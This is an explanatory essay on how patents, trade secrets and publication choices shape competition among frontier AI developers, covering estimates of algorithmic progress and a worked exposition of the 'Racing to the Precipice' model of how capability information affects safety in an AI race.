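# Patents, trade secrets and algorithm secrecy in the race to build advanced AI

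## What AI developers can hide from rivals, and by what means

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, compete to build the most capable AI systems. Each keeps some of its knowledge secret and reveals the rest through papers, patents, test scores and products. Governments influence how much companies reveal. They grant patents and enforce trade secrets, and they can order companies to publish safety tests or keep research classified. This raises the question of whether a government could make an AI race slower or safer by changing what the competitors know about each other.

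A race, in this sense, is a contest in which several teams pursue the same capability and the first to reach it gains far more than the second. The gain might be profit, military advantage or the power to decide how everyone else uses the technology. Races are dangerous because safety trades off against speed. Testing a system, securing it against theft and waiting for a fix all use time, staff and computing power that could go into making the system more capable. A team that skips these steps moves faster but accepts a higher chance that its system does serious harm. Since the harm would fall on everybody and the gain goes mostly to the winner, a team can have good reason to drop precautions that the teams would collectively prefer to keep.

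Some evidence that people behave this way comes from role-play. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which participants play governments and AI companies. The companies generally ended up racing. They stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and theft of rivals' technology was among the most common events. This evidence is soft because it rests on the recollections of the game's three lead facilitators, and because the design puts players in something like a race from the start.

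What competitors know about each other can affect both the speed of development and the risks that teams accept. A team that can read or copy a rival's methods doesn't need to rediscover them. A team that thinks it is slightly behind may take risks that it would avoid if it thought it was far ahead or had no chance of catching up. The same policy won't necessarily improve both speed and safety. In one well-known formal model of a race, teams that know each other's capabilities face a greater danger of disaster than teams that don't.

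### Method information and capability information

Discussions of AI "transparency" often fail to distinguish two kinds of information that a rival would use differently. Method information is knowledge of how a developer builds a system, including the algorithms, training recipe, data preparation and code. Capability information is knowledge of how capable a team or its systems are, without knowledge of how the team built them. For example, a rival that learns how a laboratory filters its training text has method information, which helps it build its own system. If it learns only that the finished model passes a bar exam, it has capability information, which mostly helps it make decisions, such as whether to hurry.

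A benchmark score, the result on a standard test, reveals how capable a model is but almost nothing about how to build it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for example, reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for the earlier GPT-3.5.

A patent applicant has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, but need not disclose how good its own products are. Google, for example, holds a patent on the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, and the US patent office granted the patent in July 2020. The European record of the invention, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023), traces it to a US filing of 23 May 2017.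 A competitor who read the patent on the day it was granted would therefore have learned how a three-year-old design works, but not what Google's systems could do by then.

A research paper often reveals both. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, came out within weeks of that first filing. The abstract alone describes the architecture, which relies on a mechanism called attention and drops the components that earlier designs used. It also reports a score of 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation quality, after significantly less training time than competing models needed.

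Showing that something is possible can help rivals decide what to attempt, even if the developer keeps its methods secret. Outsiders can also use a model's scores to estimate quantities that its developer would rather not publish. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power used in undisclosed training runs from hardware and usage patterns where it can. Otherwise, it may infer the figure by comparing the model's benchmark results with those of models whose computing power it knows. Such an estimate still falls far short of explaining how to build the model.

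### The assets, and the law that protects them

A rival might want any of these from a developer:

- Training methods, which include the architecture, the sequence of training stages and the many settings that engineers find by trial and error. An undisclosed method that makes training or running AI systems cheaper or better is an algorithmic secret, and some of these are short enough for one person to remember.
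- Code, the software that turns a method into a training run across thousands of chips.
- Data: what the developer collected, bought or paid people to write, and how it cleaned and mixed the result.
- Model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. Whoever has them can run the model, so a thief gets the capability without learning most of how the developer produced it. Some developers give this asset away; an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.
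- Model outputs, the text, code and images that a model produces. A company cannot sell access to a model and also hide its outputs. Rivals can use them to test the model, and can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

Four bodies of law bear on these assets, and none covers all of them well.

A patent gives its holder the right to exclude others from using an invention, usually for up to 20 years from filing. In exchange, the state requires the applicant to disclose publicly how the invention works. A patent can cover an architecture or a training method, but it is poorly suited to protecting a dataset or a file of weights.

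A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Methods, unpublished code, data and model weights can qualify. Protection requires no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret. The holder can sue people who take the information by improper means, though the legal tests vary between countries.

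Copyright protects the particular way code is written but not the underlying algorithm, so a rival may write its own program to carry out the same method. Whether copyright extends to model weights, which no person wrote, is unsettled.

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them. Developers use them to keep employees from disclosing confidential information and to forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs they buy. Developers also use contracts to restrict outside safety testers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by its reporters, that can bar a testing firm from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's consent.

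The most important distinction in a race is between patents and trade secrets. Suppose two laboratories independently discover the same training trick. If one of them patents it, that laboratory must publish how the trick works, but it can stop the other from using it, even though the other copied nothing (some countries let a prior user carry on). If it keeps the trick as a trade secret instead, it doesn't have to disclose anything, but it has no claim against the other laboratory for using what it discovered independently.

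Secrets are hard to protect when employees leave for a rival. Noam Shazeer is the first-named inventor on Google's Transformer patent. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he left Google, where he co-led the Gemini models, for OpenAI. Google keeps the patent, but he took with him whatever he remembers of its unpublished work, and only trade secret law and contract limit what he may do with that knowledge.

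### The retreat from publication

For most of the 2010s and into the early 2020s, the leading laboratories published freely. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported in 2023 that Google had published several hundred AI studies since 2019 and that OpenAI's archive held 161 research papers going back to 2016. Google's researchers had described the Transformer in enough detail for competitors to build on it, and OpenAI used it to build GPT (the T stands for Transformer).

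The GPT-4 report of March 2023 is usually taken to mark the shift toward secrecy. In it, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer-style model, trained first to predict text and then adjusted with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, how the dataset was built and the training method. The report does include pages of exam results, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%.

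One chart in it shows how fine the separation can be. OpenAI wanted to demonstrate that it could forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from much smaller training runs. It fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training and a, b and c are constants, and the forecast came out close to the real value. But the chart measures computing power in units of GPT-4's own total, which OpenAI set to 1. A competitor could see that OpenAI had its training process under good control, which is capability information about the team, and could not read off how large the run was.

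OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding the rest, competition and safety. It said it planned to show further technical details to third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those reasons against the scientific value of openness. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told an interviewer that the company had been wrong to share its research so widely, arguing that sufficiently powerful AI should not be open to all. Either reason could explain the secrecy, so outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's conduct which one motivated it. Google's reported motive was plainly commercial. Fox Business, citing the Washington Post, reported that Google decided in 2023 to hold AI papers back until it had put the findings into its own products, partly out of concern that its published research had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT.

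Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, went further by 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that it had tightened its review of papers. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the account to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. According to Nolan's summary, some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo, and staff found it harder to publish work that might reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in Google's products. The stricter review therefore held back some information about both methods and capabilities. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

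Industry-wide counts also suggest that AI developers are sharing less of their work. In 2020, the number of notable models released with open-source training code equaled the number released with no training code. In 2025, Stanford HAI found, developers released no training code for 80 of 95 notable models and open-source training code for 4. Industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022, but only 6 of the top 100 from 2024. Both comparisons call for some caution because Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand and the 2024 papers are still accumulating citations.

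*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measure, scoring 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from changes to the index, since the team rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek that had never taken part. Some of it is certainly real, though, because AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the top scorers, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

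Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power, and tended to publish evaluations of what their models can do. But Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so rivals have to guess how much of a high test result comes from ability and how much from questions the model had already seen. Companies that released their model weights could still be secretive about their methods. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models, but their average score was only 30.

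By late 2026 the leading American laboratories routinely withheld their methods, and much of the argument had shifted to information about their models' capabilities. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings independently. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what those evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Anthropic answered that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, while it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over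 full texts and said it redacts confidential information.

In November OpenAI published a measurement that laboratories normally keep secret, the log-perplexity of its models on a fixed sample of internal code. The figures appeared in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that came next, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as usual, a score of 0.76 means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki conceded that competitors can see from the numbers where OpenAI stands, but judged the need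 for shared safety measures more urgent. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that no comparable figures from other laboratories were available.

Outsiders soon used the scores to infer more than how the models ranked. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi noted that the score had barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and inferred that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period had come from later stages of training and from the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. If that is right, rivals learned something about which of OpenAI's methods had worked from a chart that describes none of them. The inference may be wrong, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years and the sample of code behind the chart is small.

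## How access to rivals' methods changes the speed of development

If every AI laboratory published its training recipes, progress would probably speed up at first, because weaker laboratories would adopt the best ones. The longer-term effect is harder to predict, because laboratories pay for research partly to gain an advantage over rivals, and they might pay for less of it if rivals could use the results immediately. Publication would also bring competitors closer together, leaving the leader less time for safety work.

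### Building on other people's results

Much of the economics goes back to Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which treats invention as the production of information. A training method can cost a great deal to find but almost nothing to share. Once it exists, society benefits most if everyone may use it for free. A spillover is the benefit that others get from a developer's research without paying for it. Spillovers reduce the developer's potential income but speed up everyone else's work.

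Information is the main input to further research. When a line of research is new, nobody knows which approach will work, so the economist Kenneth Arrow thought it best to try many and drop the less promising ones as results come in. This works well only if each project can see what the others have found, but competing firms have little reason to share their results. For example, two laboratories that keep their failures secret may both spend a month of computing time on the same useless idea.

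In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that more openness would spread existing techniques faster in the short term, though only slightly, because so much was already public. By openness he mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. Laboratories now disclose less about their methods, so publishing them would probably have a larger effect than it would have had in 2017.

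Secrecy can be especially hard on small groups, because each has to find everything for itself. Bostrom illustrated this with a deliberately oversimplified model. Suppose a system needs k separate ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. The probability of having all k ideas after y years is (1 − e^(−ry))^k for a lone researcher and (1 − e^(−rny))^k for a closed group of n researchers. With r = 0.1 and y = 5, a group of ten is about 2.5 times as likely as a lone researcher to find one idea, but about 100 times as likely to find five. If everyone published, the winner might only have to add the last idea to a common stock. A group's chance of winning would then be roughly proportional to its size, so ten researchers would have about ten times the chance of one.

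### Paying for research

The properties that make information easy to share also make it hard to sell. A buyer can't judge a secret method without seeing it, and doesn't need to pay after seeing it. A buyer who does pay can pass the method on and destroy the seller's monopoly. Property rights help, but the economist Kenneth Arrow thought they could never fully protect an invention, because using it reveals part of it and staff who change firms spread it. Firms therefore capture only part of the value of their research and do too little of it. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to other research. A firm might profit from such work only by keeping the results from everyone else, which makes research in general less efficient.

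Secrecy can raise the reward for one discovery while making the next one harder. It may also weaken the holder's motive to keep inventing. Arrow compared an established monopolist with an inventor who licenses an invention to a competitive industry. If the monopolist earns a profit of P before a large cost-saving invention and P′ after it, it gains only P′ − P by inventing, while the licensing inventor gains the full P′. With P at 10 and P′ at 15, the monopolist gains 5 and the inventor gains 15. The comparison assumes that nobody else can invent in the monopolist's market, which isn't true of today's AI companies. It would fit better if secrecy had given one laboratory a lead that its rivals couldn't close.

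Bostrom's claims about the medium term, a period long enough for new research to reach practical use, depend on who chooses the openness. If a law or a professional norm pushed all developers to publish, they would lose some monopoly profits and might cut their research budgets. They would still have reasons to do research, though:

- Rivals need time to implement a published idea, so its originator gets a head start anyway.
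- The originator may own something that the idea makes more valuable. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a better way to extract its own ore.
- Firms need to do research themselves to keep up with other people's.
- Many good researchers prefer employers that let them publish.

He couldn't say whether such a rule would speed up or slow down the field on balance.

He was somewhat more confident about the case of a single laboratory that publishes more than is in its commercial interest. He thought this would plausibly speed progress, especially if the laboratory worked on theory or better processes, because its rivals would keep most of their usual incentives and the field would get the spillovers without the general loss of reward. But he also cited a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which, under some assumptions, free inventions crowd out so much commercial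 research that growth falls.

Google's reported decision to hold back papers that might help rivals is some evidence that companies react to losing the rewards of their research. But Google reacted by publishing less, and there is no sign that it did less research. A company that can keep its methods secret may never need to cut its research budget, so this episode is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a rule that forbade secrecy.

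### The leader's margin

Bostrom viewed the long-term effects of openness about methods less favorably, considering the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. He thought openness would only modestly affect how soon that stage came, and would have a more important effect on how close the competitors were when they reached it. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

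Suppose the leading developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the controls that would make it safe. It can take that time and keep its lead if the nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is only one month behind, the delay means giving up the lead, possibly to someone less careful. The leader faces a similar choice if the safe version of its system works but runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

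This is a reason to want the leader to have a margin, which secrecy about methods can help provide. But the leader might not use that margin for safety. Bostrom also saw a political advantage in a close race, because it makes a small group less likely to monopolize the benefits of advanced AI, but he judged that the political effects of closer competition would increase existential risk overall.

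Methods that a laboratory publishes many years before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. A laboratory could publish its methods at first and become secretive later, as the leading American laboratories have done. But if it can stop sharing its methods later, its openness today is not a credible promise to share the eventual benefits.

### How fast methods improve

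How large a lead a secret provides depends on how quickly methods improve. Researchers usually measure this by how much less computing power is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* expresses a method's improvement as its compute-equivalent gain, so a method with a gain of 2 achieves the same result with half the compute.

The most widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months. This is a gain of about 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or a gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. These figures cover only pre-training,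 the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

A later estimate is about twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b captures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used one recipe at several sizes. Then they measured how fast b had risen among the most capable models and got 0.297 a year. With the average k of 0.168, the annual gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

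The estimate depends heavily on k, and the three model families imply different values of it. The Llama 2 models alone imply a gain of about 4-fold a year, and the Llama 3.1 models about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50, where 1 means that methods did not improve at all.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an existing capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, the author fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment gives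 about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things, and I'd be wary even of ones that agree. MIRI's estimate includes post-training (all the work done on a model after pre-training) and reflects the effects of distillation, while Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought the post's figures were too high but 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

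*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that give halving times between 6 and 8 months, and argues that each describes a different process. One describes the falling cost of running models, which the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

The catch-up figure is the relevant one for questions about followers. But followers catch up partly by learning from the leader's outputs and from knowing that a capability is possible, so the figure doesn't measure how fast they would improve without a leader.

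Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, and to "Chinchilla" scaling, a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes help more as compute grows. In a summary of the work, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT's FutureTech group extrapolates to the largest training runs of 2025 and estimates that changes of this kind account for 91% of all gains. A laboratory with a hundredth of the leader's compute would then gain much less than the leader from the same method.

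### Shared progress and private advantage

Google researchers published the Transformer, and DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws in 2022. These examples suggest that the most important improvements up to 2023 were public. But the evidence is biased toward published methods, because outside researchers can only test methods they know about.

Another approach is to infer private advantages from results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and fitted the equation

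ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

where y is the model's score. The period term captures improvements common to all developers, and the developer term captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute would predict. Dividing a term by β and raising 10 to that power turns it into a compute factor. For the last period compared with the first, this gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Measured from the middle of one period to the middle of the other, that is roughly 3.5 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate for all algorithmic progress.

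Developers also differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. Differences between developers explained 14–34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Private methods seem to have helped companies more in building good small models than in building the best model.

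This is the closest thing to a measurement of how much progress developers share, but it counts progress as shared even if nobody published it, as when five laboratories secretly discover the same trick. The developer term includes good data and skilled engineers as well as secret algorithms, and it could also include training data that overlaps with the test. The estimates are weakest for some of the most secretive companies. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are almost as large as the effects, and the compute figures for large proprietary models are outsiders' guesses.

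There are two more reasons for caution about the finding on the frontier. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have led the field since late 2024. They also report that compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, but they measure that growth from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out months after OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. The true growth was probably much smaller.

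### Why a capability lag is not the life of a secret

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. These estimates don't show how long a laboratory's secrets last, because a follower can match a capability without learning the method behind it, or know the method and still have a weaker model.

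Compute is the clearest reason that a follower's lag can differ from the time methods stay secret. If every method became public the day it was discovered, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would still be behind. Assuming methods become three times as efficient each year and the follower's compute stays constant, it would need almost 18 months to reach the leader's present capability. A follower with plenty of compute can make up for inferior methods by training a larger model.

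Followers also discover methods for themselves. Arrow noted that several people often make the same invention at about the same time because they build on the same earlier knowledge. This is probably common among AI laboratories, which read the same papers, hire from the same universities and work on the same problems. Seeing a rival's product makes independent discovery easier, because researchers then know that a solution exists.

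Methods also leak through theft or through staff who change employers, and distillation lets a rival copy some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) raises the question of how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. The short lag alone is not enough to show which of these routes DeepSeek took.

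Release dates also understate the lag when a company tests a model for months before selling it. The lag looks smaller still if an open-weight developer trains its model for the benchmarks.

The gaps between the closed laboratories also seem short. The ten most capable models in the 2025 benchmark study were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rose 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were probably a few months apart. Either none of them had a secret that gave it a lasting lead, or they had different secrets of similar value.

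### A toy calculation

How much would a secret be worth if it really did last four months? Suppose that methods improve by a factor of g each year, that the leader withholds all of its new methods for t months, and that its rivals find none of them in that time. The leader then needs less compute than its rivals for the same result, by a factor of

g^(t/12)

The last column of the table converts this into test scores, showing what a model that would otherwise score 50% would score with the leader's methods. The conversion uses Mertens and colleagues' finding that ten times the compute adds about 0.79 to ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the score as a fraction.

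| Improvement in methods | Secret lasts | Compute factor | Score instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 4 months | 1.44 | 53% |
| 3× a year | 12 months | 3 | 59% |
| 6× a year | 4 months | 1.82 | 55% |
| 6× a year | 12 months | 6 | 65% |

If g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year, is 3, a rival could offset a four-month secret by using 44% more compute. If g is 6, the rival would need 82% more. A twelve-month secret is much harder to offset, since the rival would need three or six times as much compute. The 2025 study gives a much wider range for g, from 1 to 50, so offsetting a four-month secret could take anywhere from no extra compute to 3.7 times as much.

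The calculation treats the leader as the source of all progress, but a real laboratory finds only some of the new methods and usually keeps only some of those secret. Rivals rediscover part of what it withholds, and they need time to make a leaked method work in their own systems. The calculation also assumes that a method is worth the same to everyone, although the largest past improvements helped most at large scale. Finally, it holds research budgets constant, so it leaves out the reward for research that secrecy protects.

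### Whom secrecy slows

The effect of secrecy depends a good deal on how many laboratories practice it. Suppose the field's methods improve by a factor of 3 a year when everyone publishes, and the leader finds 40% of the improvement (measured in logarithms, so that contributions add up). If only the leader stops publishing, its methods still improve by the full factor of 3, while its rivals' improve by only 3^0.6, or about 1.9.

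If every laboratory stops publishing, each improves only through its own discoveries. Where full sharing would give a threefold improvement a year, a leader that finds 40% of the improvement gets 3^0.4, or about 1.6 times a year, and a laboratory that finds 10% gets only 1.1. Secrecy then slows the whole field, including the leader, but leaves the leader in a better position relative to its rivals than if all had published. Rediscovery and leaks would push all these rates back toward 3. Each laboratory does best if it withholds its own work while the others publish, and the retreat from publication since 2023 seems consistent with that incentive.

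Followers may still catch up eventually. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models developers with small compute budgets that gradually approach the frontier as hardware and algorithms improve for everyone. According to the paper, proprietary innovations could slow this down considerably, but these developers should keep closing the gap in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field.

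Secrecy makes the leader faster in absolute terms only if the extra income it protects funds more progress than the leader loses when others stop publishing. That is most plausible when the leader makes most of the discoveries itself and spends its profits on compute, the largest contributor to frontier performance in Mertens and colleagues' data. It is less plausible when good ideas come from many places, or when the leader is so secure that it has little to gain from replacing its own products. A leader that pulls ahead this way could use the margin for safety work, as Bostrom wanted, or to extend its lead.

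## The model in which knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger

How a leader uses its margin depends partly on whether it knows how large that margin is. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* and concluded that a race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own.

The model's formulas support a narrower conclusion. The race is always safer if teams don't know their own capabilities. But once each team knows its own, learning its rivals' can make the race either more or less dangerous.

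The model covers only information about how capable each team is. Each team's capability is fixed before the race starts, so no team can improve by learning how a rival builds its systems.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

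The payoffs are:

- 1 for a team that wins without a disaster
- 1 − e for each losing team if the winner avoids a disaster
- 0 for everyone if there is a disaster.

The number e measures enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a team with e = 0.4, which regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. A company with nothing against its competitor might still have a high e because losing would put it out of business.

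The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 0.5, one point is more than the largest possible difference in capability, so the weakest team could beat a fully safe rival by taking no precautions. If μ is 10, two teams differ in capability by more than three points on average, and cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

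Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. In every case, cutting safety makes a team more likely to win, but also makes a disaster more likely if that team would have won anyway.

### When no team knows any capability

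Suppose teams don't know even their own capabilities. They are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore εes/μ. The expected cost is ε/n, because the extra risk matters only in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

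s = μ/(en)

or 1 if μ/(en) is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en, and zero otherwise. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster.

### When each team knows only its own capability

In the private-information case, a team can adjust its safety to its own capability, x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to give up some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)^(n−1), the chance that the other n − 1 teams are all less capable.

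By cutting its safety, a team overtakes rivals that are slightly more capable than it is. How many it overtakes depends on how closely the scores are bunched. Let s′(x) be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Each extra unit of capability then adds 1 − s′(x) to a team's score, so a cut of ε lets the team pass rivals with capabilities up to about x + ε/(1 − s′(x)). Its chance of winning rises by about

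ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1))

As before, each extra win is worth e times the team's safety. The cost is ε(x/μ)^(n−1), the extra risk multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting the two equal and canceling the common terms leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

The solution is a straight line:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 0.5, the divisor is 1.5. A team with capability 0.6 then chooses a safety of 0.4, while a team with capability 1.5 or more takes every precaution.

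To get the overall probability of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average the risk 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner. The result is

- 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)^n / ((n + 1)μ^n) if μ is at or above it.

### When everyone knows everyone's capability

In the public-information case, the outcome depends on the two most capable teams. Call the difference between their capabilities Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to choose a safety just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent between the two when

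s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so that s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, because the runner-up would gain by undercutting any higher level. If the lead is at least e, the leader chooses 1.

Armstrong and colleagues don't say what the runner-up does. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) do, using a more general model of two competing states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. When they remove luck from the model, the runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. As long as the lead is no larger than e, the two scores are then equal and the leader wins the tie, so it would lose if it were any more careful.

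For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2, with e = 0.5. The leader chooses a safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the runner-up chooses 0.2. Both score 1.0, and the leader's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

Averaging over all the leads that could occur gives an overall probability of disaster of

- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) if μ is at or above it.

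### The risks for two teams

The table applies these formulas to a race between two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

One row can be checked by hand. When e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk with private information is 1 − 2/(3 × 1.5), or 0.56. With public information it is 1 − 1/1.5 + 0.125/1.5, or 0.42.

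Risk falls in every column as μ rises, because there is less to gain from cutting corners. It falls much faster with private information than with public information. When μ doubles from 2 to 4, the private-information risk drops to a quarter of its level at 2, while the public-information risk drops to a little over half.

### Weak teams and close seconds

With private information, only weak teams cut safety. The most capable team wins, so the winner will have cut safety only if every team is weak. With public information, even a strong leader will cut safety if the runner-up is close behind.

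Two examples show how much this matters. Both use e = 0.5 and μ = 2:

- Teams with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.2 are both fairly strong. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 0.93, and the risk of disaster is about 7%. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 60%.
- Teams with capabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 are weak and far apart. With private information, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, so the risk is 60%. With public information, it can see that its lead is large enough to take every precaution, and the risk is zero.

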